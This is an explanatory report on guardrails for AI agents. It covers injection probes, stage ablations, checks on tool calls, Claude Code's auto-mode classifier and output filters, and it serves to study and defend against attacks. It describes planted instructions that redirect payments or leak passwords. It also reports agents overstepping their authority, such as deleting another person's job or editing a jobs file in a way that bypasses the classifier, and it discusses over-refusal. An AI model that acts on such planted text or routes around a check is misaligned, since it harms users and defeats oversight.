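|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, without extended reasoning | 17.44%, 4.11% | 38, 26 |
| Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23, 15 |
| Opus 5, with extended reasoning | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13, 4 |
| Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning | 0.31%, 0.09% | 7, 5 |

In each of these rows, the probes stopped roughly 70% to 75% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. This is the best available evidence that the detector itself helps. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 helped even more, cutting successful attempts by 92% with extended reasoning and no probes.

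Much of this benefit is lost when an attacker can keep trying. For Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, the probes reduced successful attempts by 70% but the number of breached scenarios by only about a third. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for the older Opus 4.6 operating a computer through a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection each time they try, so 200 attempts is a deliberately hard test.

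How much a safeguard helps also depends on its quality. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The company's old safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm used 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection that it had withheld from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked private data or financial fraud. The firm ran each scenario ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

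But attacks rarely succeeded with auto mode off, either. Without additional safeguards, their average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If this average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, a model with no guardrail would have about an even chance of withstanding all of 720 independent attempts. The test therefore provides very little evidence about what the guardrail adds. Even a clear difference would not have shown the effect of the probe alone, since auto mode also checks actions.

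The attacks may have been too weak for these models. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimized against Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. The firm also supplied its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying models.

The same scenarios were more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, because it failed often enough without a guardrail for a guardrail's effect to be visible. Running GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex failed in 19.03% of attempts with full access (about 137 of 720) and 5.83% in its Auto-review mode (about 42 of 720). However, Auto-review is a permission mode, not a document detector. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

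The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. A fixed test set cannot rule out attacks from outside it, and Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher's attack from outside the test set succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in up to 80% of attempts.

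### Measuring what one stage contributes

Switching a guardrail off and counting the extra failures works well enough for the Claude Code probes, because without them the agent reads the same text with no warning. In a gateway with several stages, however, switching one off can mean several things, because each stage receives only what the earlier ones send it.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied this problem on BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group. BARBICAN sits between an assistant and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. Its early stages settle most cases with fixed rules and comparisons with known attacks. A small neural classifier then judges the borderline items, and the gateway blocks anything still unresolved. Of the 25,000 test prompts, half of which were attacks,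 7,453 reached the classifier.

The researchers first removed the classifier in three ways. They then kept it but replaced its verdicts with a constant label, either malicious for every item or harmless for every item.

| Change to the classifier | Gateway decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Removed, with its items treated as allowed | 674 |
| Removed, with its items left unresolved | 135 |
| Removed, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
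| Always "malicious" | 12 |
| Always "harmless" | 140 |

Most of the 674 decisions did not result from the classifier's judgment, though an ordinary report would probably have credited it with all of them. Treating the classifier's items as allowed also disabled the rule that blocks unresolved items, and that rule had been stopping most of the attacks.

The constant verdicts isolate the classifier's own influence. "Always malicious" blocks everything that reaches the stage, so a real classifier can improve on it only by releasing harmless items. If A is the set of items that the gateway would release on a "harmless" verdict, then

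gain over "always malicious" = harmless items released − attacks released ≤ harmless items in A

In BARBICAN, all 152 items in A were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could have done no better than a stage that always answered "malicious". The actual classifier released 12 of the attacks, so the gateway would have done slightly better with that constant answer.

Two features of the gateway caused this. Of the traffic that reached the classifier, 96.82% was malicious, which left only 237 harmless items to release. The release rules were also so strict that the gateway could not release any of those 237, even if the classifier judged them harmless.

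Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced the classifier with Prompt Guard 2, a public detector from Meta that separated attacks from harmless items far better, but only 16 of the 25,000 decisions changed. The detector correctly recognized 202 harmless items, and the gateway still blocked them all. When the researchers put the detector in an earlier stage, where its scores helped decide which items went on to the classifier, 1,015 decisions changed. The gateway then caught slightly more attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts.

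The 96.82% partly reflects a test set in which half the prompts are attacks. BARBICAN sent about 58% of attacks and 2% of harmless prompts to the classifier. If only 1% of a shop's traffic were malicious and these rates held, about three quarters of the items reaching the classifier would be harmless. A good classifier would then have many wrongful blocks to correct, but BARBICAN's release rules would still prevent it from correcting them. In a separate set of real records, 44% of the items that reached the classifier were attacks. Prompt Guard 2 recognized 114 of the other items as harmless, but the gateway released none of them.

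A final stage can be useful. The researchers also simulated a cascade of public classifiers with looser release rules, in which 48% of the traffic reaching the last stage was malicious. The last classifier made 972 more correct decisions than labelling everything malicious would have, and 519 more than labelling everything harmless. The request-screening cascades in the previous section depend on a similar arrangement, in which the second check can overrule the first one's false alarms.

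These measurements cover one gateway and one simulation, and they test the classification of prompts, not whole tasks carried out by an assistant. The group's own generator produced more than 80% of the main test set. BARBICAN caught 81% of attacks on that set but only 31% on the separate records, where it also blocked 18% of harmless items. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how well gateways work in general. The argument about constant verdicts doesn't depend on these figures, as long as one item's verdict doesn't affect how the gateway handles later items.

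Few developers make this comparison. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defenses, and for 16 of them the developers had measured the parts by removing or isolating them. No developer tried a constant verdict or reported what share of the traffic reaching a later stage was malicious. The researchers recommend publishing that share, the number of harmless items the stage can release, and exactly what turning a stage "off" meant. A team that already has a test set needs only two more runs to test the constant verdicts.

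## Checking a tool call before it runs

When the shop's model proposes a refund, the harness has the tool name and all the arguments (the $40 amount, the order and the card). A check on the call can therefore compare the proposed refund with the shop's policy and the customer's request. Checks on the customer's message or a product page run earlier, before it is known what the assistant will do with the text. The check on the call is also the last one that can prevent the refund.

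For assistants that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a proxy between the assistant and the tool server is a convenient place for this check. As Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the proxy can receive each call and apply permission rules before forwarding it.

A check needs to consider a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing the amount of scheduled payment 7. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect scheduled payment 6, the user's Spotify subscription, to an attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule based only on tool names has to allow both or block both.

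### Fixed rules

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows a fixed rule for a refund tool, written in Cedar, a language for access rules. The rule permits a refund only if the logged-in user is named John and the amount is below $500. The software denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

Such a rule produces the same result every time, however persuasive the customer is. But someone has to translate the policy into a rule correctly, and even this short example contains a mistake, because the rule blocks a refund of exactly $500 while the stated requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less".

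According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, the rule is also limited to the call's input and the user's identity, so it can't use the conversation or the order record. It would stop a $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle, but not a $95 refund of the whole order. *Progent* (2025) describes similar rules that allow or forbid a tool based on its arguments and can also specify how to handle a blocked call.

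*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) adds a store of facts to fixed rules. A language model translates a written policy into rules once, before deployment. Ordinary code then applies the rules to each call, using the stored facts. The code fills the store only from tool results and the user's own messages, so it does not record an agent's claim that the customer has agreed. The rules include prohibitions, such as a ban on changing basic-economy flights, and preconditions, such as a requirement that the customer confirm a change first. When the relevant fact is missing, the code allows the call under a prohibition but blocks it under a precondition.

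Rules translated by a model often fail when software applies them literally. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify the user, so the assistant could never have authenticated anyone or used any tool. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer because of structural defects like this one.

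Other rules are well formed but wrong. A telecom company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying transcripts of successful runs, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

They tested the airline and retail rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, with a 26-billion-parameter model as the agent. The violation rate is the share of state-changing calls, such as cancellations and exchanges, that break a separate set of handwritten rules based on the same policy. With the rules, it fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the retail drop is smaller, from 13.6% to 5.3%. The agent completed about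 as many retail tasks with the rules (50.2%) as without them (52.4%).

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two clauses for which the software had never produced a rule. One of these clauses limits refunds to the original payment method or a gift card. The handwritten test rules also omitted both clauses until an audit of the test revealed the gap, and the violation rate measured before the audit was only 3.3%. A shop that writes its own rules can leave the same gap in both the guardrail and the test meant to check it.

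### A model that judges authorization

A fixed rule can't easily determine whether a customer asked for a particular refund, because that depends on the meaning of the conversation. A language model can try. The judge in *ToolFence* (2026) receives one proposed call with its arguments and the user's authenticated request. It decides whether the request requires the call, or whether the call is a faithful step toward what the user asked for. The harness can also provide the source of each argument, which may be the user, a named tool or the agent's own model. The judge is instructed to deny the call if it is uncertain.

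The shop's refund tool shows how the two methods differ. Suppose its fixed rules set a $500 limit and can use payment records, while its judge is given the conversation and the proposed call but no order or payment records.

| Proposed refund | Fixed rules | Model that judges authorization |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for the cracked kettle | Allow | Allow |
| $4,000 for the cracked kettle | Block: over the limit | Probably block: implausible for a kettle |
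| $95 for the whole order | Allow: under the limit | Should block: the customer complained about one item |
| $40 for a second kettle that arrived intact | Allow | Probably allow: nothing in the call shows which kettle it is |
| $40 to a card that the customer names but never paid with | Block: wrong payment method | May allow: the customer asked for it |

Rules and language-model checks make different mistakes, so developers have reason to use both. Rules are much faster, and those of Yu and colleagues check a call in microseconds. When the same researchers rebuilt a competing system that uses a language model to check every state-changing call, their simulations took 74% longer on average.

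### Claude Code's three tiers

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a model's judgment. Interactive terminal sessions have started in this mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Those in the first tier run without further checks. They include tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and anything the user has specifically allowed. The harness doesn't apply any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the classifier.

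The second tier contains edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without a check, because they are routine and the developer can review them later through version control. The third tier contains everything else: shell commands, web requests, outside tools, work handed to other agents, and file operations outside the project. A classifier checks each of these actions before it runs.

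The classifier is a general language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) with a long prompt. It is prompted to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. It checks the action against more than twenty rules, which prohibit things such as irreversibly deleting data, weakening security settings or changing other people's work. It then considers a short list of exceptions and, finally, whether the user authorized the action.

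Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block deletions like this because the job might have belonged to somebody else.

The classifier runs in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it gets the same prompt again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage can therefore reuse nearly all the computation already done on the prompt.

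### What the classifier reads

The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes all tool results and everything else the agent wrote.

The agent's own text could mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Tool results can contain planted instructions, and although a separate probe screens them for the agent, the classifier is safer not reading them. It can often judge a tool call correctly without them. For example, if a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, the classifier can recognize that the user did not ask for this, even though it never reads the file.

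Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and contains more of the agent's own account of events. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

With this design, the classifier can't trace where an argument came from. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the agent may have found the ID in a query or made it up, and the two cases look identical to the classifier. At the shop, such a classifier would receive the order lookup and the proposed refund, but not the order record that connects them.

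By August 2026, Anthropic had begun to restore selected facts to the classifier's input. The classifier now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also receives information on whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted. Anthropic has also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

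### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic published three measurements when it introduced auto mode. The first row below gives the false positive rate, and the other two give false negative rates.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

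The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. However, it caused about six in ten of the final misses on the overeager actions by allowing actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% is the most relevant of these figures for an ordinary user, but also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 were all actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so the test excludes dangerous actions that everyone overlooked.

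In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly treated the user's approval of something related as approval of the act itself. A user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Likewise, approving one action does not approve the next similar one. At the shop, this would be like refunding a toaster because the customer had asked for a refund on a kettle. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

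The false positive rate looks tiny, but it applies to every call. Over 100 independent harmless calls, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. Real calls are not independent. A session that repeats the same unusual but harmless command may suffer several wrongful blocks while most sessions have none, so the true share of affected sessions is probably lower. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial of any kind, whether right or wrong.

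As with request screening, most blocks may still be mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic's test sets do not show how often dangerous actions occur.

### What the red-teaming measured

Later in 2026, the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and many other kinds of failure. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it the extra repository facts described above.

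Apollo then tested the new version of the classifier on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, both shared and withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% was measured on Apollo's deliberately malicious attacks and the earlier 17% on 52 overeager actions with no malicious intent, so the lower figure does not show an improvement. The combined figure also includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making its changes, so the result on the withheld attacks is better evidence that the classifier improved in general. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

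### An independent test with vague requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode on vague requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user is honest but often unclear about which items the agent may act on. An answer key lists the permitted items for each request, and any action that affects anything else counts as unsafe.

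Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model labeled each one using the answer key. A human reviewer checked a sample of 50 labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

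File edits made up 36.8% of all the actions, and auto mode let them all through unchecked. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it opened the file that listed the jobs and deleted the entry. It was not trying to avoid the classifier, which would have judged the command but never received the edit. Most of the unsafe edits occurred in the storage cleanup tasks, where they accounted for 49 of 78 misses. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that in version 2.1.288, file operations that Claude Code allows inside the working folder still skipped the classifier.

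This probably matters less often in practice than in the test. The test used stand-ins for the real command-line tools and kept the state of jobs and services in project files, so editing a file had the same effect as running a command. On most real clusters, editing a local list would not cancel any jobs. The gap is more serious for teams whose project files control live systems, for example through a tool that automatically applies configuration changes.

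When the classifier judged an action, it seemed to respond more to how sweeping the action was than to whether the user had authorized it. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. On requests about production systems and other high-impact targets, it blocked 34.8% of safe actions, compared with 9.2% for low-impact targets, and still missed 74.7% of unsafe ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

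Ji and colleagues do not think their 81.0% refutes Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items with similar names side by side, whereas Anthropic collected its cases from ordinary work.

Both kinds of test have a blind spot, because a check only rules on calls that the agent happens to propose. If the agent ignores a planted instruction, nobody learns whether the check would have stopped it. Sharma and colleagues therefore generate calls that a task does not need and present them directly to the check, at each point where the agent could act. They score the result as

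leakage = Σ w(c) over the needless calls allowed / Σ w(c) over all needless calls

where the weight w(c) rises from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible act that affects other people or money. They applied this to five systems, including auto mode. Two of the five had nearly equal leakage, within 0.009 of each other, yet differed by 37 percentage points in how many legitimate tasks they let the agent finish.

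### Stating the scope of the authorization

Part of the high miss rate on AmPermBench arose because the checker had not been told the rules. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. They counted an action as out of scope if it named a target outside the answer key's permitted set. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorized ones. Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%, and Qwen Code's approved 80% and blocked 31%. Statistically, none of the three was clearly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorized one.

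Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of ticket numbers without saying that colleagues' files are off limits, though they were off limits under the answer key.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, such as permission to delete only Alex's files for the authentication component in the development area. They reran the checkers on the recorded actions with and without this sentence.

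| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with stated scope | Authorized actions blocked, without and with stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting a threshold can't achieve. The table also shows that single verdicts are unstable. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of its 24 out-of-scope actions in the original runs and 67% of the same actions here, although nothing had changed.

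Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of a stated scope. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and the harness treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

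These results also bear on Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from the classifier. Yang and colleagues ran the same procedure with several models and found that tool results did not reduce misses when the scope was unstated (58% without them, 62% with them). When the scope was explicit, tool results reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The difference was largest for job cancellations, where the command contains only an identification number and the owner's name appears in an earlier query. Tool results cut those misses from 60% to 4%. A classifier that never receives tool results can't reliably apply a rule such as "only Alex's jobs", however clearly the user states it. But the study included no planted text in the checkers' input, so it doesn't measure the risk that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

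Codex's checker made a different mistake. It rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. When the scope was stated, it correctly gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating, but it rated 30 of them only moderately risky and approved 16 of those 30.

Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. In 384 complete reruns with the added sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

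These are best-case figures because the researchers took the scope from the answer key, so it was always complete and correct. A vague request also does not fully excuse the checkers' errors, because by Anthropic's own standard, a target the agent picked for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

Real users may not supply such precise limits. Yan asked people without a software background to set standing rules for an agent by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which leaves the decision for later.

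Software can also predict the scope. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small classifier to read a task description and choose which of 15 permissions the agent should receive before it starts. Weighted by severity, limits based on an employee's department removed 27.9% of the unneeded exposure that comes from granting every permission. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. However, the classifier also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, which came from an imaginary company. Noyan had set 10% in advance as the maximum for real use.

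### After a block

When a check stops a call, the customer may still have a legitimate request. In auto mode, the harness returns the denial to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. A person becomes involved only after repeated denials. The rules compiled by Yu and colleagues also return the policy clause that the agent broke, so it can, for example, ask the customer to confirm.

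Suppose the shop's model proposes to refund the whole $95 order. The check blocks the call because the customer reported only a cracked kettle, and returns that reason to the model. The model then proposes $40, and the harness sends the new call through the same check, because even with the right amount it could have the wrong order number.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tri-Guard, a 9-billion-parameter model that returns one of three verdicts before each tool call: proceed, update or refuse. It returns "refuse" when the request as a whole is harmful, and the agent then declines without using the tool. It returns "update" when a legitimate task has something harmful mixed in, such as a planted instruction. The agent then receives written feedback, revises its plan and resubmits it, up to three times.

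The researchers tested four agents on Agent Security Bench, with instructions planted in tool results. The averages were:

| Guard | Attacks that achieved their goal | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| The same 9-billion-parameter model without special training | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| Tri-Guard | 7.8% | 72.7% |

The untrained model stopped slightly more attacks, but mostly by making the agent abandon the whole task. After being trained to ask for revisions, the model let through a few more attacks, but the agent completed nearly three times as many tasks. Of 1,885 "update" verdicts, 93.4% led to a final verdict after one more round, and 2.5% reached the limit.

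Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Tri-Guard reads the agent's plan and the results of earlier tool calls. This lets it give specific feedback, but exposes it to the same planted text and persuasive reasoning as the agent.

Each revision also gives a bad call another chance to pass. If verdicts are independent, a check that misses 17% of overeager actions has about a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of passing at least one of three overeager versions. Yu and colleagues guard against a related problem by letting each confirmation count only once. If a refund fails, the agent has to ask the customer again before retrying.

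A check on tool calls can block unauthorized actions, but it cannot make an agent carry out a task that it wrongly declines. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models pairs of nearly identical requests, one authorized and one not. With no information about who was allowed to do what, the models handled both requests correctly in 5.8% of pairs. A list of the user's permissions and a label showing who wrote each document raised this to 49%. A perfect check that blocked every unauthorized call would have raised it only to 63%. In the remaining pairs, the models failed to carry out the authorized request, and the reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive.

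## Filtering the answer, and how it compares with screening the request

The shop's assistant writes its answer after the refund has gone out, so an output filter can't stop the refund. It can still change what the customer reads, and it's the only check that works from the assistant's actual answer rather than a prediction of it.

### Holding the answer or checking it as it streams

The simplest output filter waits for the complete answer, checks it, and then releases, edits or withholds it. OpenAI's *Examples*, a page of sample code for the company's guardrails library, labels this mode "Blocking (slow)". In the alternative, "Streaming (fast)", the user reads the answer while the checks run.

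Most of the delay in blocking mode comes from waiting for the assistant to finish writing. Suppose the shop's model writes 50 tokens per second and an answer has 400 tokens. With streaming, the customer sees the first words almost immediately, but a filter that needs the whole answer leaves the screen empty for eight seconds. The verdict adds very little to that delay. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that a current NVIDIA chip writes a 14-token verdict in 27 milliseconds with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 39 milliseconds with a 4-billion-parameter one, not counting the time to read the text.

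Many systems compromise by checking the answer in chunks. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses chunks of 200 tokens by default. If the harness holds each chunk until the filter has checked it, the shop's customer waits about four seconds for the first text. Smaller chunks shorten this wait but require more checks, and the early checks have less text to judge. If the harness shows each chunk immediately, the customer doesn't wait for the filter but may read harmful text before the filter stops the answer.

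Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers updated their score after every token. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained the output classifier to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole answer would be harmful. It stops the answer as soon as the score crosses a threshold, so one misjudged token can end a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem in the probe for the next version by averaging its scores over 16 tokens during training and using a running average in deployment.

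The software around the filter also has to stop the answer when the filter flags it. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers, and one reported attack appeared to defeat the system completely. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after each flag.

An output filter may also skip some text that looks like an answer. In OpenAI's agent software, output guardrails run only on the last agent in a workflow. If the shop's refunds agent reports back to a front-desk agent that writes to the customer, the output guardrail checks only the front-desk agent's text.

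### What only the answer reveals

Suppose a customer asks when a kettle will arrive, and the order record includes the courier's private phone number. The request and the lookup are both legitimate, but the assistant copies the number into its answer. A filter on the answer can mask the number. OpenAI recommends using output guardrails for this, to validate or redact the final answer before it leaves the system.

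The assistant may also make a claim that its sources don't support, for example that an electric kettle is safe on a gas stove. To catch this, the filter needs the product page as well as the answer. The shop should keep this check separate from the one for harmful content, because She et al. found that attaching documents changes the verdicts of output guards too.

Sometimes the harm comes entirely from the model. For example, a customer asks how to get rid of a smell in a kettle, and the assistant suggests combining two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. No check on the request could reasonably have blocked that question.

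A request can also look dangerous when the answer is harmless. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that this is the main cause of over-refusal. A model will often decline a harmful request on its own or reply with a warning, but an input-side check blocks the request regardless of what the model would have said. Their alternative, OutGuard, uses the internal activity of a model that handles text and images to try to predict whether its answer will be harmful.

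Some of their evidence supports the argument. They retrained an existing detector, LoD, on labels that described the answers. On their main test with the model LLaVA, the share of safe cases it blocked fell from 63% to 11%. However, the share of harmful answers it missed rose from 0.3% to 9.5%, and the retraining data included examples that closely resembled the test.

The change helped much less on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. OutGuard still blocked 58% of them with the LLaVA model and 63% with Qwen, which is hardly usable, though the other detectors blocked 71% to 100%. One of those detectors, ProGuard, blocked 78% even though it examines the finished answer, so judging the answer doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself.

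An output filter also can't undo what has already happened. Masking the courier's number hides it from the customer, but the model has already received the number and may have put it into an earlier tool call. If the filter withholds an answer after a refund, the shop needs a replacement message that still tells the customer about the refund.

Filtering the answer also means the developer pays to generate answers that are then blocked. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which describes a privacy check on requests, gives this as a main reason to screen input, since the check can stop an attack before the agent uses any computing power on a response. The paper treats output filters and tools that remove personal data as layers to add to the request check.

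### The Jev study

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares screening requests with reviewing answers in the same pipeline. Jev is a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgment a developer describes. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used it to guard Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and limited each answer to 120 tokens.

Of the 970 prompts used, 720 were labeled "harmful": 520 from the benchmark AdvBench and 200 from the unsafe part of XSTest. The other 250 were harmless XSTest prompts written to sound dangerous, such as one asking how to choke an opponent in judo.

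The study compared three set-ups:

- **No filter.** Every prompt goes to the model.
- **Input gate.** Jev scores the prompt and blocks it if the probability of harm is at least 0.5.
- **Tiered gate with answer review.** Jev blocks prompts that score at least 0.9 and passes those below 0.3 without further checks. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer, and Jev blocks the answer if it scores at least 0.5.

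The researchers generated one answer per prompt and applied every set-up to the same stored answers and scores. This also let them work out what the tiered gate would have done without the answer review.

| Set-up | Harmful-labelled prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Input gate | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
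| Tiered gate without answer review | 47 of 720 (6.5%) | 4 of 250 (1.6%) |
| Tiered gate with answer review | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

Nearly all of the reduction in answered harmful prompts came from screening the prompts. Without its review step, the tiered gate is an input gate with a threshold of 0.9, and it reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 527 to 47. Adding the review step prevented answers to seven more, but it also blocked six answers to harmless prompts.

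Only 79 prompts, or 8.1%, reached the review. Jev blocked seven of the 36 answers to harmful-labelled prompts (19%) and six of the 43 answers to harmless ones (14%). With numbers this small, the difference is little evidence that the reviewer could tell the two groups apart. The similar rates partly reflect how difficult the cases were, since the gate had already settled the clear ones.

The review had one advantage over a strict input gate. The gate blocked the question "What is suicide?", while the tiered set-up let the model answer and then found nothing wrong with the answer. But the review also blocked an answer about staging a massacre for a TV show, although the input gate had let the request through.

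#### Comparing the set-ups at the same refusal rate

The first comparison is slightly unfair because the input gate was much stricter than the tiered one. Cognetti and Krishnamachari therefore adjusted the thresholds until both gates refused the same share of harmless prompts.

When both gates refused 4.0%, the input gate answered 4.6% of the prompts labelled harmful, fewer than the 5.6% answered by the original tiered gate with answer review. After the researchers also tuned all three thresholds of the tiered gate, it answered 3.9% of the prompts labelled harmful and sent 3.0% of prompts to review. When both gates refused 10%, the input gate answered 2.4% and the tiered gate answered 2.1%.

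Even these small gains may not be real, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison. When they chose them on 60% of the prompts and tested on the other 40%, both set-ups answered 2.8% of harmful-labelled prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones, because the tiered set-up never used the answer review at the chosen thresholds. This was one split of a small dataset, so it doesn't prove that the review is useless, but the study gives no good reason to add it.

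#### What the numbers leave out

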